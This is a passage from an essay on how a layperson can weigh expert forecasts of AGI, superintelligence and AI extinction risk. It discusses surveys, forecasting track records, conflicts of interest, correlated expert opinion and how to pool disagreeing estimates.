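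The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a different question for a panel report published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This figure, which sceptics often cite, measures opinion about one method of reaching AGI. Someone can doubt that larger language models will be enough and still expect researchers to find what is missing by 2040.

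| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply? | 50% by 2047 |
| The same | The same | When could they do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | The same two questions | 50% by 2042 and by 2098 |
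| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475, mostly academics | Will scaling up existing approaches produce AGI? | 76% say it is unlikely or very unlikely |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Experts | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when? | 80%; if so, 2050 |
| The same | Superforecasters | The same | 80%; if so, 2047 |

Hardly any surveys ask about superintelligence by name. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports one, an online poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 21% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25. But about 6% thought it already existed, so some respondents can't have been using Bostrom's definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI would rank among technologies by 2040. Experts gave it an 11% chance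 of reaching the highest level, comparable to the rise of humans.

Low response rates are another reason for caution. In the survey of December 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. If only a tenth of researchers replied, the share among all of them could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a self-selected group, the audience at a Harvard event, gave a median of about 50% on a similar question, ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023.

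AI Impacts did a good deal to avoid that problem. According to its *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation didn't mention risk, researchers were offered payment, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of 5%, so that figure can't be due to worried people being more likely to take part. This defends the sample well, but it also means that many of the experts were answering a question they had hardly considered. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

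### How good are their predictions?

Experts in a subject aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. Over nearly two decades from the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Forecasters also need to be calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and most experts get little practice at this. Tetlock later found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, forecast consistently well, often without special knowledge of the subject.

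In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and experts. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their penalties on the logarithmic score were 3.8 and 2.5, while a forecast of 50% would have received 0.69. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should, on this result alone, favour the experts by nearly four to one.

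About one in forty of a well-calibrated forecaster's 2.3% predictions will still come true, so one miss proves little. But both groups also underestimated AI's scores on other tests in the tournament, and the experts have since made a similar mistake. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked what time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year, using tasks that a model completes 80% of the time instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by December, a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened, so the experts were slow to account for a system that already existed. The institute has concluded that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

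One way to correct for this is to move every date earlier. If AI reaches each milestone in half the time experts expect, their forecast of 2050 becomes 2038. This assumes that the same error applies to a forecast of 24 years as to one of eight months, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

The missed predictions are not independent. A single unexpected improvement in how companies train language models to reason could explain the Olympiad result, the other test scores and the longer software tasks. If so, forecasters were surprised once, and progress could just as easily be slower than they expect next time. Researchers in the 1960s overestimated future progress after early programs succeeded at puzzles and proofs. More recently, expert forecasts moved later between 2016 and 2023 for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years.

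The missed predictions also concern tasks with a clear score. Nobody has scored a forecast that machines will exceed people at running a hospital or judging which scientific problems matter, let alone at everything. When the institute checked the short-term forecasts from its tournament, it found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about long-term threats. A good record of forecasting next year's models is a reason to trust someone's forecasts for the year after, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts about superintelligence.

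### Who gains from being believed?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction from AI at about 50%, with no time limit. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard way of training language models on human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk"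 of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

AI companies need to impress investors, so their optimistic predictions of when superintelligence will arrive deserve less weight. What they gain from warning of extinction is less clear. Some critics regard the warnings as advertising, but such warnings also encourage politicians to restrict the industry. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and he gave up his job to make it. His account is therefore good evidence of what his colleagues believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since sincere people who work together can share a mistake.

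Most of these people also volunteered to speak. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with twelve current and former staff of three leading AI companies. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the series, admits that it found them through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

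People on both sides have an interest in the answer. Yann LeCun, who argues that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, left Meta and founded a company that is developing a different kind of AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising language models. Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and now works there, though he published his forecast years before he joined. A novice who ignored everyone with an interest in the answer would have hardly anyone left to listen to. She can give more weight to people whose claims go against their own interests, and to claims that others can check.

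Expert opinion can be biased by who chooses to enter a field, as well as by money. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, about 72% of those who specialised in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers in general. The specialists knew the arguments best, but many had presumably entered the field because they already believed. Similarly, people who expect superintelligence are more likely to work on it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The interviews can't show whether the staff had seen better evidence inside their companies or had joined because they were already convinced.

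The fear of looking foolish biases testimony in the other direction. Few scientists used to discuss superintelligence in public, but more probably took it seriously. Coxon says that people still hide their opinions. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. In San Francisco, though, the embarrassing opinion may now be that nothing much will happen. Surveys that don't publish names avoid much of this pressure, which is a reason to prefer them to interviews and open letters.

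### When a hundred signatures count as three

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such warnings should be taken seriously because many leading experts signed, including many outside the industry. But the number of signatories can overstate the strength of the evidence, because people who agree may not have reached their views independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Since they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

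Most experts are neither followers nor fully independent. Suppose that n experts each estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging their estimates is then as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

**n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

If the correlation between experts' errors, r, is 0.3, a hundred experts are worth 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.26, independent ones. Adding more experts barely helps, because no number of them can be worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33. If r is 0.1, the hundred are worth about nine. Nobody has measured r for experts on superintelligence, but they read the same papers and look at the same test results, and many of them know one another, so their errors are probably correlated.

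*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from the AI Impacts surveys. The models had learned from much the same text, which probably included reports of those surveys, so their answers are an extreme case of opinions that are not independent.

When people change their minds at the same time, their views are harder to interpret, because they may be responding correctly to the same evidence or to one another. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, several of the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved together when its dates shifted later and then earlier again. Sceptics are no more independent, since many of them repeat arguments they first heard from LeCun or Marcus.

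An outsider can learn more from people who reached similar conclusions by different methods than from another hundred signatures on the same letter. Davidson counted years, researchers and computation, while AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers for their judgement. Both gave AGI a probability that was neither tiny nor close to 1, although Davidson's was much lower.

### When the experts disagree

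Prizes can't settle how seriously to take warnings about AI, because experts who disagree have won the same one. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks that now dominate AI. Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024. International Business Times reports that in September 2026 he said a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Bengio thinks that AI as capable as people may be only a few years away. LeCun has dismissed the fear of extinction as nonsense.

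The experts disagree less about whether superintelligence is possible than their quarrels suggest. LeCun has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, and Marcus also expects AGI in time. They mostly dispute the date, the method and the danger. In 2022, for example, Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI wouldn't exist by the end of 2029, which makes his doubt easy to check. LeCun's and Marcus's views therefore don't support the claim that superintelligence is impossible.

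A novice can at least compare the arguments about the danger. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". It is fair to demand this of anyone who predicts extinction without saying what would count against the prediction.

Philosophers debate how people should respond when someone equally well placed to judge disagrees with them. David Christensen imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and both are usually right. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in her own. Others reply that the friend who did the sum correctly has the better reason for her answer and may stick to it. Adam Elga adds that people who disagree about many connected questions seldom regard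 each other as equally reliable, because each counts the other's opinions as mistakes. This may be why Hinton's and LeCun's views have converged so little.

The layperson is in an easier position because she has no calculation of her own to defend. Suppose one group of experts gives superintelligence by 2040 a 60% chance, another gives it 2%, and she has no reason to prefer either. Her probability should be about 31%. If she weights the groups equally, the first group's 60% keeps her average from falling below 30%, however low the second group's estimate is, and the second group's 2% keeps it from rising above 51%, however high the first group's is. So when experts seriously disagree and she trusts both sides about equally, her probability should be neither very low nor very high. To get down to 3%, she would have to give the first group less than 2% of the weight.

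The rule needs a limit, because almost any strange idea has a distinguished supporter. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, insisted that large doses of vitamin C were effective against cancer. Doctors tested the idea in controlled trials during the 1970s and 1980s and found no benefit, so a patient had no reason to settle on a view halfway between Pauling's and the trial results. No comparable test has settled when superintelligence will arrive. The surveys also show that people beyond a few famous names take it seriously, although low response rates leave their exact number uncertain.

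Disagreement also doesn't justify an estimate of 50%. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave AI about a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it about 0.4%. The two groups had months to persuade each other and hardly changed their estimates. Someone who trusted them equally would estimate about 1.7%, and someone who also gave weight to Irving or Hubinger would go higher. How much higher depends on how far she trusts people whose work on AI safety reflects a belief that the danger is large.
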